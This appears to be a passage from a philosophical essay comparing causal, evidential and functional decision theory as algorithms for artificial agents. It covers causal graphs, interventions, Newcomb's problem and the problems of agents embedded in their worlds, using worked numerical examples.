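The causal input can be much larger than the credences, though. Suppose there are 1,024 possible worlds, half of them for each of two acts. Specifying the credences takes 1,023 independent numbers. For each act, a centred imaging function divides the credence of each of the 512 worlds where the act isn't performed among the 512 where it is. Specifying this for both acts takes another 523,264 numbers. Dependency hypotheses can greatly reduce this number by treating many worlds alike, but someone has to specify the hypotheses.

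Learning could be a more serious difference. Bayesian updating specifies how credences should change in response to evidence, so two agents with the same prior and evidence end up with the same credences. The defender needs a similar rule for causal beliefs.

For uncertainty about which causal story is true, ordinary updating is enough. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 each to a clerk who listens to the choice and a clerk who follows a sealed prediction. She watches three trials in which a coin that nobody could have predicted decides what a volunteer announces. A listening clerk matches the announcement 90% of the time, and a clerk with a sealed prediction matches it 50% of the time. If the box matches all three times, her credence in the listening clerk rises to

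0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.85

If the volunteers had made their own choices, both clerks would have matched them 90% of the time, so she would have learned nothing about which clerk she faced. She therefore needs evidence that distinguishes the two clerks, but she doesn't need a new learning rule.

Updating on evidence doesn't settle which imaging function to use. Two programmers can have the same credences about every possible world, including about what would happen in trials with a coin, and still disagree about whether supposing an act should keep the contents of the box or the accuracy of the prediction fixed. Any observation changes their credences in the same way. Neither ever sees what would have happened if the agent had done the other act, so neither has to change her imaging function in response to evidence.

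A principle connecting supposition with experiments could settle their disagreement. For instance, it might require the causal probability of a full box given one-boxing to equal the probability the agent expects when a coin makes the choice. With a sealed prediction, that probability is 0.5, so the accuracy function's 0.9 would be a mistake. This principle is substantive, and neither Joyce's theorem nor Bayesian updating supplies it. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to Judea Pearl's work for an account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment.

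### Uncertainty about the supposition rule

A programmer who can't decide on a supposition rule might give the program several. Blackwell extends Joyce's framework this way, giving the agent a set of credence functions and a set of supposition rules. The agent prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected utility under every pairing of a credence function with a supposition rule.

A program with several rules for assigning probabilities can give clear advice when the same act is best under all of them. Blackwell uses a story of Joyce's in which a man in a rough neighbourhood offers to "protect" a parked car for $10. A smashed windshield costs $400. Suppose the first rule gives a 10% chance that the man smashes it if paid and a 90% chance if not. Paying then costs $50 on average and refusing costs $360. If the programmer adds a second rule that sets these probabilities at 30% and 70%, paying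 costs $130 under that rule and refusing costs $280. Paying is better under both rules, so the program pays. If she adds a third rule that sets the probability at 50% either way, paying costs $210 under that rule and refusing costs $200. Paying is no longer better under every rule, so the program has no preference.

The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the set includes both imaging functions. A program that averaged them equally would one-box instead, so the programmer also has to choose how to combine them.

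She can't avoid choosing the rules by including them all. Blackwell's definition lets a rule move the credence to any world where the agent does the supposed act. With every rule in the set, the program would prefer paying only if the worst result of paying were better than the best result of refusing. The worst result of paying is a loss of $410 and the best result of refusing is no loss, so the program wouldn't prefer paying. Blackwell leaves learning and updating for future work, so the extended theory doesn't yet specify how evidence could remove a rule from the set.

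## Do causal graphs close the gaps?

Joyce's theory requires the programmer to supply an imaging function, which can take more than half a million numbers for a problem with 1,024 possible worlds. The causal graphs that Judea Pearl and others developed are a compact alternative. A graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Ten yes-or-no variables can describe 1,024 worlds. If none of them has more than three direct causes, the model takes at most 10 × 8 = 80 numbers, which supply the credences as well as the causal information.

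### The algorithm

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define the causal value of an act as the expected utility given the agent's observations and an intervention that sets the act. The whole procedure is short:

```
choose(graph, act_variable, options, utility_variable, observations):
    for each option a:
        g = a copy of graph
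        cut every arrow into act_variable in g
        set act_variable to a in g
        value(a) = expected value of utility_variable in g, given observations
    return the options with the highest value
```

The cutting step has an exact formula. Before any intervention, the probability of a complete assignment of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given its direct causes. Intervening on the act A deletes A's own factor:

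P(v | do(A = a)) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ)

Here v is an assignment in which A has the value a, and the product runs over every variable except A. Assignments that give A another value have probability 0. This is the truncated factorisation formula.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's character causes both its act and the prediction. The agent is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer by character and always acts accordingly, and the predictor reads its character correctly 90% of the time. The probability that the agent is a one-boxer, takes one box and finds it full is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45, as in the original table of four worlds. The intervention do(one-box) deletes the middle factor, which linked the act to the character:

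| Character | Opaque box | Conditioned on one-boxing | After do(one-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Full | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| One-boxer | Empty | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Two-boxer | Full | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Two-boxer | Empty | 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

After do(one-box), the box is full with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The probability is the same after do(two-box), so the program computes a value of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If a clerk instead decides whether to fill the box after hearing the choice, the graph has an arrow from the act to the box. The intervention cuts only the arrows into the act, so this arrow remains and the values become $900,000 and $101,000.

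This procedure can be written as a program if it is given a finite graph with complete tables, a list of acts, a utility variable and a rule for ties. Two competent programmers who implement it will get the same answer from the same input. It can evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to do, because the tables have an entry for every value of the act. It still needs a convention for observations that would be impossible after the intervention, since conditioning on them means dividing by zero.

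The program may be slow on a large graph, but that doesn't make it less precise. Some methods save time by exploiting the missing arrows, but no known method is fast on every graph.

The algorithm also settles the other choices that the standard formulas left open, although not everyone will like how:

- The programmer doesn't have to choose a partition of states, because the program adds up complete assignments.
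- It intervenes first and conditions on the observations afterwards, which is the order Gallow attributes to Christopher Hitchcock. An agent that enters "the prediction will turn out to be right" as an observation will therefore one-box.
- It uses whatever credences the graph contains about the agent's character. In Death in Damascus, a man who starts out 90% confident that he will stay goes to Aleppo, with no further deliberation.

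### Cutting arrows instead of comparing worlds

Interventions replace the ranking of worlds by similarity. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, illustrates this with Pearl's firing squad example. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals. Two executioners, X and Y, each fire if and only if the captain signals, and either shot kills the prisoner.

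Suppose the court gives no order and nobody fires. To find out what would have happened if X had fired, a program based on similarity has to decide whether X firing without a signal is a smaller departure from reality than the captain signaling. A program based on the graph replaces the rule for X with "X fires" and keeps the other rules. The captain still doesn't signal, Y still doesn't fire, and the prisoner dies. The programmer doesn't have to break ties between worlds or choose a time for a small miracle.

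Stern reports James Woodward's complaint that Lewis's criteria for similarity are too unclear to give definite answers, even for someone who has already ruled out backtracking. With a causal graph, choosing between the two imaging functions for Newcomb's problem becomes a matter of deciding whether to draw an arrow from the act to the box. A programmer who wants one-boxing to raise the probability of a full box to 0.9 has to draw that arrow. She is then claiming that today's choice influences what the predictor did yesterday, and others can dispute that claim without discussing which act is rational.

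Graphs do complicate the logic of counterfactuals. Stern describes Rachael Briggs's result that modus ponens fails when one counterfactual contains another. In the firing squad example, suppose the court gives the order and both executioners fire. Setting X to "fires" cuts the arrow from the captain to X, so it is true that if X had fired, then if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would still have died. X did fire, so modus ponens would imply that if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would still have died. But that is false, because neither executioner would have fired.

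So setting a variable to the value it already has can change the model. This doesn't affect the algorithm above, which makes one intervention and then computes the utility. It would affect a program that makes a second intervention within the first, because the programmer would have to decide whether to keep the first cut.

### Is a choice an intervention?

The algorithm cuts the arrow from the agent's character to its act, although the character causes the act. The usual justification is that a choice works like the coin in a randomised trial. Technically, an intervention on a variable is an outside cause that can set the variable to any value and is independent of the variable's other causes.

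Stern derives the effects of interventions from the causal Markov condition, which requires each variable, given its direct causes, to be independent of everything it doesn't affect. The condition implies that an intervention on the act carries no information about the agent's character, and therefore none about the prediction.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used this framework to reinterpret the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists. They attribute it to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. According to Stern, they hold that both sides can calculate expected utility in the same way and disagree only about whether someone who decides is intervening. Hitchcock extends their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Stern agrees with Hitchcock that anyone analysing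 a decision problem should use a causal model to make their assumptions explicit.

Pearl thinks agents should regard every real decision as an intervention, but Stern disagrees. He imagines a predictor who is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over the air pressure, so it has no reason to think it can act independently of whatever the predictor detected. Stern concludes that this agent should follow evidential decision theory and one-box.

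Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, adds that a robot still has to decide even if its program fully determines its choice and leaves no room for an outside cause. He also points out that some outside causes are the wrong kind. If random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes made it take one box, they would count as interventions in the technical sense. But the agent has no control over them, so what happens when they occur is a poor guide to what it should choose.

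These objections don't make the algorithm vague, since a program can cut the arrows whether or not an outside cause exists. They matter for precision only if the agent should account for its uncertainty about whether it is intervening.

Stern considers a rule that averages an act's causal and evidential values, weighting the causal value by the agent's credence c that it is intervening. With a 90% accurate predictor, an agent following this rule would two-box only if c were above 799/800. An agent with any serious doubt about its independence from the predictor would therefore one-box.

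Stern rejects the rule because of the example of Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for her Halloween costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. A weird obsession with Halloween leads children to colour their skin and also gets them ostracised at school. Moriah suspects the obsession may be influencing her intention, but she is sure iron deficiency isn't. The averaging rule treats colouring her skin as evidence of both the obsession and iron deficiency, so it makes her worry about fatigue for no reason.

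His solution is to add the agent's intention to the graph as a variable, with arrows from whatever may influence it, and to evaluate each intention without cutting those arrows. Moriah's intention then counts as evidence about the obsession but not about iron deficiency. The result is no longer orthodox causal decision theory. Under it, Paul should not press the button that kills psychopaths, and sometimes a person should not smoke even when smoking is only a sign of a gene that causes cancer. It also requires a graph of what causes the agent's intentions, which the original algorithm did not need.

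### Where to put the choice

Even programmers who always cut the arrows have to decide which variable represents the choice. Anna Salamon's forum essay *Decision theory* describes three options for an agent in Newcomb's problem:

- **The action.** The program sets what the agent does and leaves the prediction alone, so it two-boxes.
- **The innards.** The program sets the physical circuitry that produces the action. The predictor scanned that circuitry, so the prediction changes too, and the program one-boxes.
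- **The output of the algorithm.** The program sets the result of an abstract computation that both the agent and the predictor carry out. It one-boxes, and it also cooperates with any other agent that it thinks runs the same algorithm.

If we set the character instead of the act in the graph above, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, even though the graph, the tables and the truncated factorisation formula stay the same. Salamon identifies causal decision theory with setting the act, and a causal decision theorist could add that rule to the algorithm in one line.

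That line wouldn't settle the argument in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012). Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976 but came to believe that causal decision theorists should one-box. He separates the decision, a mental state, from the action that carries it out.

Spohn introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check your intention, and if it finds that you intend to drink, you get the money whether or not you later do. If you leave the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink. But if you decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. He thinks you should then decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

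In Newcomb's problem, he likewise draws an arrow from the decision to the prediction and another from the decision to the action. Every arrow represents ordinary causation forwards in time, and the agent should decide to one-box. Ellery Eells had also included the decision as a separate variable, but in his graph some earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. The decision doesn't influence the prediction, so the agent should two-box.

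The two graphs disagree about when the agent decided. This could be an ordinary factual question, but the story of the boxes doesn't specify the answer. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to say someone was committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, and he calls this the weak part of his account. He suggests that an agent is committed early enough "simply by being rational". But then we need to know whether one-boxing is rational before we can tell whether a rational agent was already committed to it, which makes his graph hard to use as an independent input.

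MacDermott and colleagues use one type of graph to compare the main decision theories. In their mechanised graphs, each variable has an additional parent that determines how it responds to its other causes. For the act, this parent is the agent's decision rule, such as "always take one box". In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has one arrow to the act and another to the mechanism behind the prediction. The theories then differ in which variable they set and which arrows they cut:

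| Theory | Operation on the graph | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the act and cuts nothing | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Causal | Cuts the arrows into the act | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateless causal | Cuts the arrows into the decision rule | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Functional | Cuts the arrows into the decision rule, in a graph of logical dependence | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

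An updateless theory doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. This matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. An updateless agent sticks to a rule it would have wanted the predictor to find, even when it can see the money.

The wording of that problem also matters. If the predictor predicted the act, an agent could decide to one-box only when the million was missing, and every prediction would be wrong. The graph would then contain a loop from the act to the prediction and back, which causal graphs don't allow. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by letting the prediction depend on the decision rule instead of the act. The formalism helps with precision here because a program can detect the loop and reject the problem as badly specified.

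In the twin problem, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code. With the payoffs from *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, each player gets $200 if both give away a token and $100 if both keep theirs. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other player gets $300. Cutting the arrows into the agent's act does not change the twin's choice, so keeping is worth $100 more whatever the twin does. But if setting the agent's decision rule also sets the twin's, giving is worth $200 and keeping is worth $100.

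MacDermott and colleagues trace the difference between the last two rows of the table to two meanings of "intervening" on the rule: changing the result of compiling the code on the agent's own machine, or changing how that code compiles everywhere. They point out that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. The first meaning fits Pearl's physical notion of causation, which a causal decision theorist can adopt explicitly. The second relies on logical dependence, and nobody can yet say how to discover that by observation and experiment.

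### Where the graph comes from

Data alone often can't determine a graph. Suppose half of the people surveyed exercise. Of those, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the rest. Stern uses the causal Markov condition to derive that two correlated variables must be related in one of three ways, and all three fit these figures. Exercise might improve sleep, good sleep might give people the energy to exercise, or something else, such as an easy job, might cause both.

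Now let sleeping well be worth 100 to an agent and let exercising cost it 20:

| Graph | Value of exercising | Value of not exercising |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes good sleep | 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Good sleep causes exercise | 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

Surveying more people would only make the percentages more exact, but measuring other variables can help. If X and Y are independent of each other but both are correlated with Z, the simplest explanation is that X and Y both cause Z. This inference assumes there are no hidden common causes and no two influences that happen to cancel out.

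In an online dispute about decision theory, one participant demanded an algorithm he could follow step by step that would take the standard examples as input and return an act. He also offered real data, including data for deciding whether to give a patient HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV. The other replied that the algorithm was easy once the graph was available, since it only had to return the act A with the highest expected utility given do(A) and the observations. He asked whether the first participant really wanted an algorithm for turning a verbal description of Newcomb's problem into a graph.

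Some made-up figures show what the critic was worried about. Suppose a hospital has these records:

| Illness | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 100 | 72 |

A new patient arrives, and nobody knows how severe her illness is. If severity influenced which patients received the drugs, the program cuts the arrow from severity to treatment. Half of all the patients are severely ill, so it calculates a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% chance of survival with treatment and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% without. But if the hospital assessed severity after the treatment, and the treatment influenced it, there is no arrow into treatment to cut. The program then calculates 58% with treatment and 72% without, and withholds the drugs, even though the 200 records fit both graphs perfectly.

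I think the reply to the critic is right about the decision rule, because these two programs differ only in their graphs. But an artificial agent that starts with the records doesn't have an answer until it also has a graph. Here, the dates of the assessments would probably be enough to choose the graph, and a doctor could check them without knowing any decision theory.

Evidential decision theory doesn't avoid the problem entirely. The participant who gave the reply said that someone using either theory would rely on causal common sense to apply the records to a new patient. For example, we expect each drug to work similarly in two people because it acts on human biology, and we ignore the positions of the stars.

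Experiments can provide the information missing from the records. MacDermott and colleagues suggest finding similar agents who face the same problem, assigning them acts at random, and recording their observations and the resulting utility. In Newcomb's problem, half the agents assigned to one-box would find the $1 million, so the causal value of one-boxing would be $500,000.

They add that whoever assigns the acts must do so from outside, so that the predictor can't foresee the assignment. If the predictor could foresee it, 90% of the agents assigned to one-box would find a full box, and their average payoff would be $900,000. The programmer also has to judge which agents are similar enough, but she doesn't need to know beforehand which act causal decision theory should recommend.

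### When the agent is unsure of the graph

Often an agent won't be able to run the experiment before it has to act. Stern's solution is to treat each combination of a graph and a set of chances as a dependency hypothesis K, and average over them as Lewis did:

U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(do(A = a), K)

C(K) is the agent's credence in the hypothesis, and V is the value of intervening to do a if the hypothesis is true. If the agent in the sleep example has credence c that exercise improves sleep, exercising is worth 30 + 30c and not exercising is worth 50 − 30c, so the agent should exercise if c is above 1/3.

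The hypotheses are easier to use than Lewis's because they don't have to describe everything the agent cares about in complete detail. But Stern requires the variables to include every common cause of any two of them. An agent that isn't sure whether some factor is a common cause should include it and divide its credence between graphs where it is and graphs where it isn't. The number of possible graphs grows quickly, from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five, so a program would usually have to consider only some of them.

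Stern argues that the order of averaging matters, and Schwarz shows why with a numerical example. Suppose an agent is certain that an act has no influence on a good outcome but is unsure of the chances. It gives credence 0.5 to a hypothesis on which the act and the outcome each have a 90% chance of happening, and 0.5 to one on which each has a 10% chance.

If the program averages the chances first and then conditions on the intervention as an event, doing the act is evidence for the first hypothesis. The probability of the outcome is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the agent does the act, and 0.18 if it doesn't. If the outcome is worth $100, the agent would pay up to $64 to do something it knows has no effect. Stern's formula calculates the value within each hypothesis before averaging, so it gives $50 either way.

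Stern presents this as an objection to Pearl's rule. A programmer could also avoid the mistake by adding a variable to the graph for the unknown chances, with arrows to the act and the outcome, because the program would then cut the arrow into the act. Either way, "maximise expected utility given do(A)" needs a further instruction to handle uncertainty about the model.

Schwarz thinks that Stern's averaging makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can consider one causal model in which the box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Within each model, conditioning on the act can't change the probability that the box is full, so the agent can calculate the expected values, $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, without cutting any arrows. As Schwarz says, this is basically the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the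 dependency hypotheses. It works only if the programmer treats the contents of the box as settled in each model. If she used a single model in which the box had a 50% chance of being full, conditioning on the act would give the same values as evidential decision theory.

The agent's initial credences in the graphs can have a lasting effect on what it recommends. Suppose one programmer starts with credence 0.2 that exercise improves sleep and another with 0.5. Observing what people choose to do can't settle the disagreement, just as the volunteers' own choices couldn't reveal whether a clerk was listening. So the first programmer's program will keep recommending against exercise, and the second's will keep recommending it. But if ten people exercise because of a coin flip and eight of them sleep well, the programmers' credences rise to about 0.63 and 0.87, and both programs recommend exercise.

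## Can the agent's act be located in a model that contains the agent?

The intervention algorithm takes the name of an act variable as input, so whoever runs it must already know which part of the model is the agent's act. Soares and Fallenstein call causal decision theory underspecified for this reason. An accurate model of a robot would contain transistors, and an accurate model of a person would contain neurons, but neither would contain a single variable called "the act", and the theory has no rule for constructing one.

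They have in mind an ideal procedure that would take a description of an environment and an agent in it, and return the best act available to that agent. They accept that nobody could run it, but they think programmers who can't define the best decision in theory probably aren't ready to write shortcuts for finding it in practice.

### From transistors to an act

For many machines, an engineer could identify the act by hand. If a robot is facing Newcomb's boxes, she might define its act as the signal on the wire to its arm at noon. Soares and Fallenstein agree that drawing such a boundary often seems possible, but they expect problems where the line between agent and environment blurs. They mention a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which would have evolved an oscillating circuit in simulation. On real hardware, it instead turned the tracks on its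 motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A boundary around the motherboard would have left out those computers, whose signals helped produce the output.

Another of their cases is an agent that spreads itself across several machines. Suppose three machines run copies of one program and vote on whether to open a valve. The valve opens if at least two vote for it. Opening it adds 100 to the whole system's utility, and each vote to open it subtracts 1. One of the machines has credence 0.9 that the other two will both vote to keep the valve closed, and 0.1 that they will both vote to open it.

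If a programmer treats this machine's vote as the act, the vote can't change the result. Voting to open the valve is worth 0.1 × 98 − 1 = 8.8 and voting to keep it closed is worth 9.8, so the program votes to keep it closed. If the programmer instead treats all three votes together as the act, opening the valve is worth 97 and keeping it closed is worth 0. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the same point about two robots with identical code in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. A robot might think it controls both robots' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

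A causal decision theorist can reply that the two programmers have described different agents, a single machine and a group, and that the theory gives a clear recommendation for each. This seems right, but it means someone has to identify the agent before the theory applies.

Even with a clear boundary, it can be unclear how to intervene on the act. Many arrangements of transistors would make the robot's arm reach for the opaque box. A program that conditions on the reach doesn't have to choose one, because the agent's credences already give each arrangement a weight. An intervention sets the act from outside, and "set the act to reaching" doesn't specify which arrangement to produce. The ambiguity is harmless if the arrangements have the same effects on everything the agent cares about.

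### An agent that heats its own hardware

They don't have the same effects in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a model without individual transistors could account for this. They find it plausible that a causal graph could capture the problem, but say it isn't yet obvious how.

Some invented figures show what the difficulty is. A robot can carry a crate along a smooth path, which is worth 100, or a jerky one, which damages the crate slightly and is worth 80. It takes the smooth path if and only if it first runs a long search. The search heats the processor, and there is a 30% chance that the robot will shut down on the way and deliver nothing. The robot starts with credence 0.5 that it will run the search. The results depend on how the programmer draws the graph:

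| What the programmer treats as the act | Smooth path | Jerky path |
|---|---|---|
| The movement, with no variable for heat | 100 | 80 |
| The movement, with the search and its heat as earlier events | 85 | 68 |
| The search and the movement together | 70 | 80 |

Adding a variable for heat isn't enough to get the right answer. In the middle row, the program cuts the arrow from the search to the movement, so it supposes a smooth path that no search produced. The chance of shutting down is then 15% whichever path it supposes. Only the last programmer puts the act early enough for its effects to include the heat from the search.

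The theory's defenders can say that the robot makes two choices, whether to search and then how to move. Once it has searched, the heat is there anyway and it should take the smooth path. Before that, it should decide not to search, because searching leads to 70 and not searching leads to 80. This is a good analysis, but the programmer has to notice that searching is an act. A program that treated every heat-producing step of its reasoning as an act would have to deliberate about each one, and the deliberation would produce heat too.

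An evidential program gets 70 and 80 even from the graph in the middle row, because a smooth path is certain evidence of a search. In this respect the overheating case is a problem for causal theory in particular. The evidential program succeeds because it treats an act as evidence about the act's causes, which is also why it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Which acts could a deterministic program have taken?

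A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. Soares and Fallenstein ask which other acts were available to it, and what would have happened if it had taken one of them. They set the first question aside. The rules of chess determine which moves are available, but nobody would have listed "become a radio" among the circuit's available acts.

Determinism need not stop an agent from comparing its options. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) holds that a good decision process should be deterministic, and points out that the agent doesn't know its output while it is still considering its choices. But a program that can read its own source code might work out what it will do before it has finished deciding.

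Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that only wants money can take $5 or $10. The agent knows its own code and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P. An agent that searches for long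 enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Causal decision theory uses interventions instead of this kind of "if". In a causal graph of the problem, do($10) yields $10 even if the agent is certain to take the $5. Supposing that the agent takes the $10 doesn't contradict its code either, because an electrical fault could send the arm to the $10 even though the code returns "take the $5". Such a fault would be a small miracle of the kind that causes trouble in Ahmed's bets, but it wouldn't break a law of logic.

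In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) puts the agent's reasoning inside the model. One variable represents the agent's decision theory, another represents its beliefs about the world, and an equation determines the act from both. Supposing a different act is then an ordinary intervention on the act variable, so the calculation works even when the agent is deterministic and part of its own model.

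Sjölander's model has a variable for the act from the start. Demski and Garrabrant argue that identifying the act is the difficult part. If we can imagine putting different agents into the same problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, and they call making this division "most of the work". An agent inside the world can't observe that division.

### Do evidential and functional theory avoid the problem?

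Evidential theory also has to identify the event of the agent's doing a particular act. It has more trouble than causal theory if the agent knows what it will do, because conditioning on an act with zero probability requires dividing by zero. Giving every act a small positive probability avoids the division by zero but doesn't guarantee a sensible result.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes the better of two paths only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, damage subtracts 20, and the chance of damage is one in a million. Conditional on going right, the agent expects 10 − 20 = −10, so it goes left. Going right remains a sign of damage only because the agent reasons this way. A causal program removes the arrow from the cosmic rays to the act in its model, calculates the right path's value as almost exactly 10, and goes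 right.

Demski and Garrabrant consider forcing the agent to try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each act leads to. They think this still goes wrong in some cases, such as when an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer couldn't foresee a single random theft, and might not punish it, but would never hire an agent whose policy is to steal. The random trials would therefore make stealing look better than it is as a policy. A causal decision theorist might accept the results of these trials for a guard who already has the job, because a theft now can't change the interview, so this part of the dispute is about which advice is right.

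Functional decision theory requires more than either rival, because the agent supposes that its decision procedure returns a different output. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) says that updateless decision theory, which relies on the same kind of supposition, is also underspecified, and that its graph is much harder to build. The programmer has to represent the agent's algorithm as a single variable and find every other place in the world where that algorithm runs. An opponent might run it in another programming language, or copy the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise.

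One of their two attempts doesn't need to locate the agent. The program has a description of the whole environment, including the agent, and searches for proofs of statements like "if my algorithm returns *cooperate*, the payoff is 2". It starts with the best payoff and works down. Against an identical opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to the top payoff of 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

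The method can fail when used to assess other programs. Suppose a program always returns "low" in an environment that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". Because the program provably never returns "medium", one can prove the statement "if it returns 'medium', the payoff is 3". If the search tries "medium" before "high", it wrongly identifies "medium" as the best act. Soares and Fallenstein report that this error doesn't arise when the agent being assessed is itself running the method. Even then, the method needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it doesn't cover environments that involve chance.

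The three theories therefore need different things from the programmer:

| Theory | What the agent supposes | What the programmer has to locate | If the agent is certain it won't do the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | That it does the act, treated as evidence | The event of doing the act | The value is undefined |
| Causal | That it does the act, with the act's own causes cut off | The act, separated from its causes | The value is still defined |
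| Functional | That its decision procedure returns the act | Everything in the world that depends on the procedure | The supposition may be mathematically impossible |

### Supposing that a function returns something else

A mathematical function could not have returned a different output for the same input. So if a function returns "two-box" for Newcomb's problem, then "if it returned *one-box*, the box would be full" is a *counterpossible*, a counterfactual that starts from something impossible. In the 2018 essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the function returned "one-box", the box would be both full and empty.

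Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised credences would still be probabilities. The agent would be certain that the function returns "one-box", and would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which can entail that the function doesn't. But Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use for their theory, assumes that suppositions keep credences coherent. Schwarz further asks what else should stay fixed. If we suppose that the function returns something different for one problem, it is unclear whether its outputs for all the others stay the same.

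He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who one-boxes. Such agents are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops a similar idea. "My decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function or to whichever function the agent happens to run. An agent might have credence 0.5 that it runs a function that one-boxes and 0.5 that it runs one that two-boxes. To suppose that its algorithm returns "one-box", it can move all its credence to the worlds where it runs the one-boxing function. This doesn't require it to suppose anything impossible.

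The problem returns if the agent is certain which function it runs and remains certain under the supposition. Kocurek thinks this is rare for people, who don't have that kind of access to their own reasoning. But it may be a reasonable assumption for artificial agents that can read their source code, which are the agents functional decision theory was designed for.

Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, considers the problem solvable. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the usual ranking by similarity, and others add variables for mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek prefers to treat the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. If we keep the agent's "not" separate from the "not" in the theorist's probability axioms, the agent can suppose a contradiction in its own language while its credences obey the axioms. This answers Schwarz's worry about coherence.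 But Kocurek admits that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, so two programmers could still choose different ones.

Causal decision theory doesn't need any of this as long as the agent supposes a physical movement. This gives it an advantage over functional theory, and over evidential theory when the agent can predict itself. Its weakness, as the overheating robot showed, is that cutting an act off from its causes requires deciding where the act begins.

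### Recent models of agents inside their worlds

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) puts the agent's acts and its surroundings into one probability model. It starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment. AIXI treats its environment as something it controls from outside, as a person does with a video game. The paper's variant, joint AIXI, predicts its own acts by the same rules as everything it perceives. This makes it a form of evidential decision theory, because each act changes the probability the agent assigns to each model of the world.

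Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment that just repeats each act back to the agent. For some sequences of acts, it never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the act. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the acts, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. They also prove that a small correction to Joint AIXI's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

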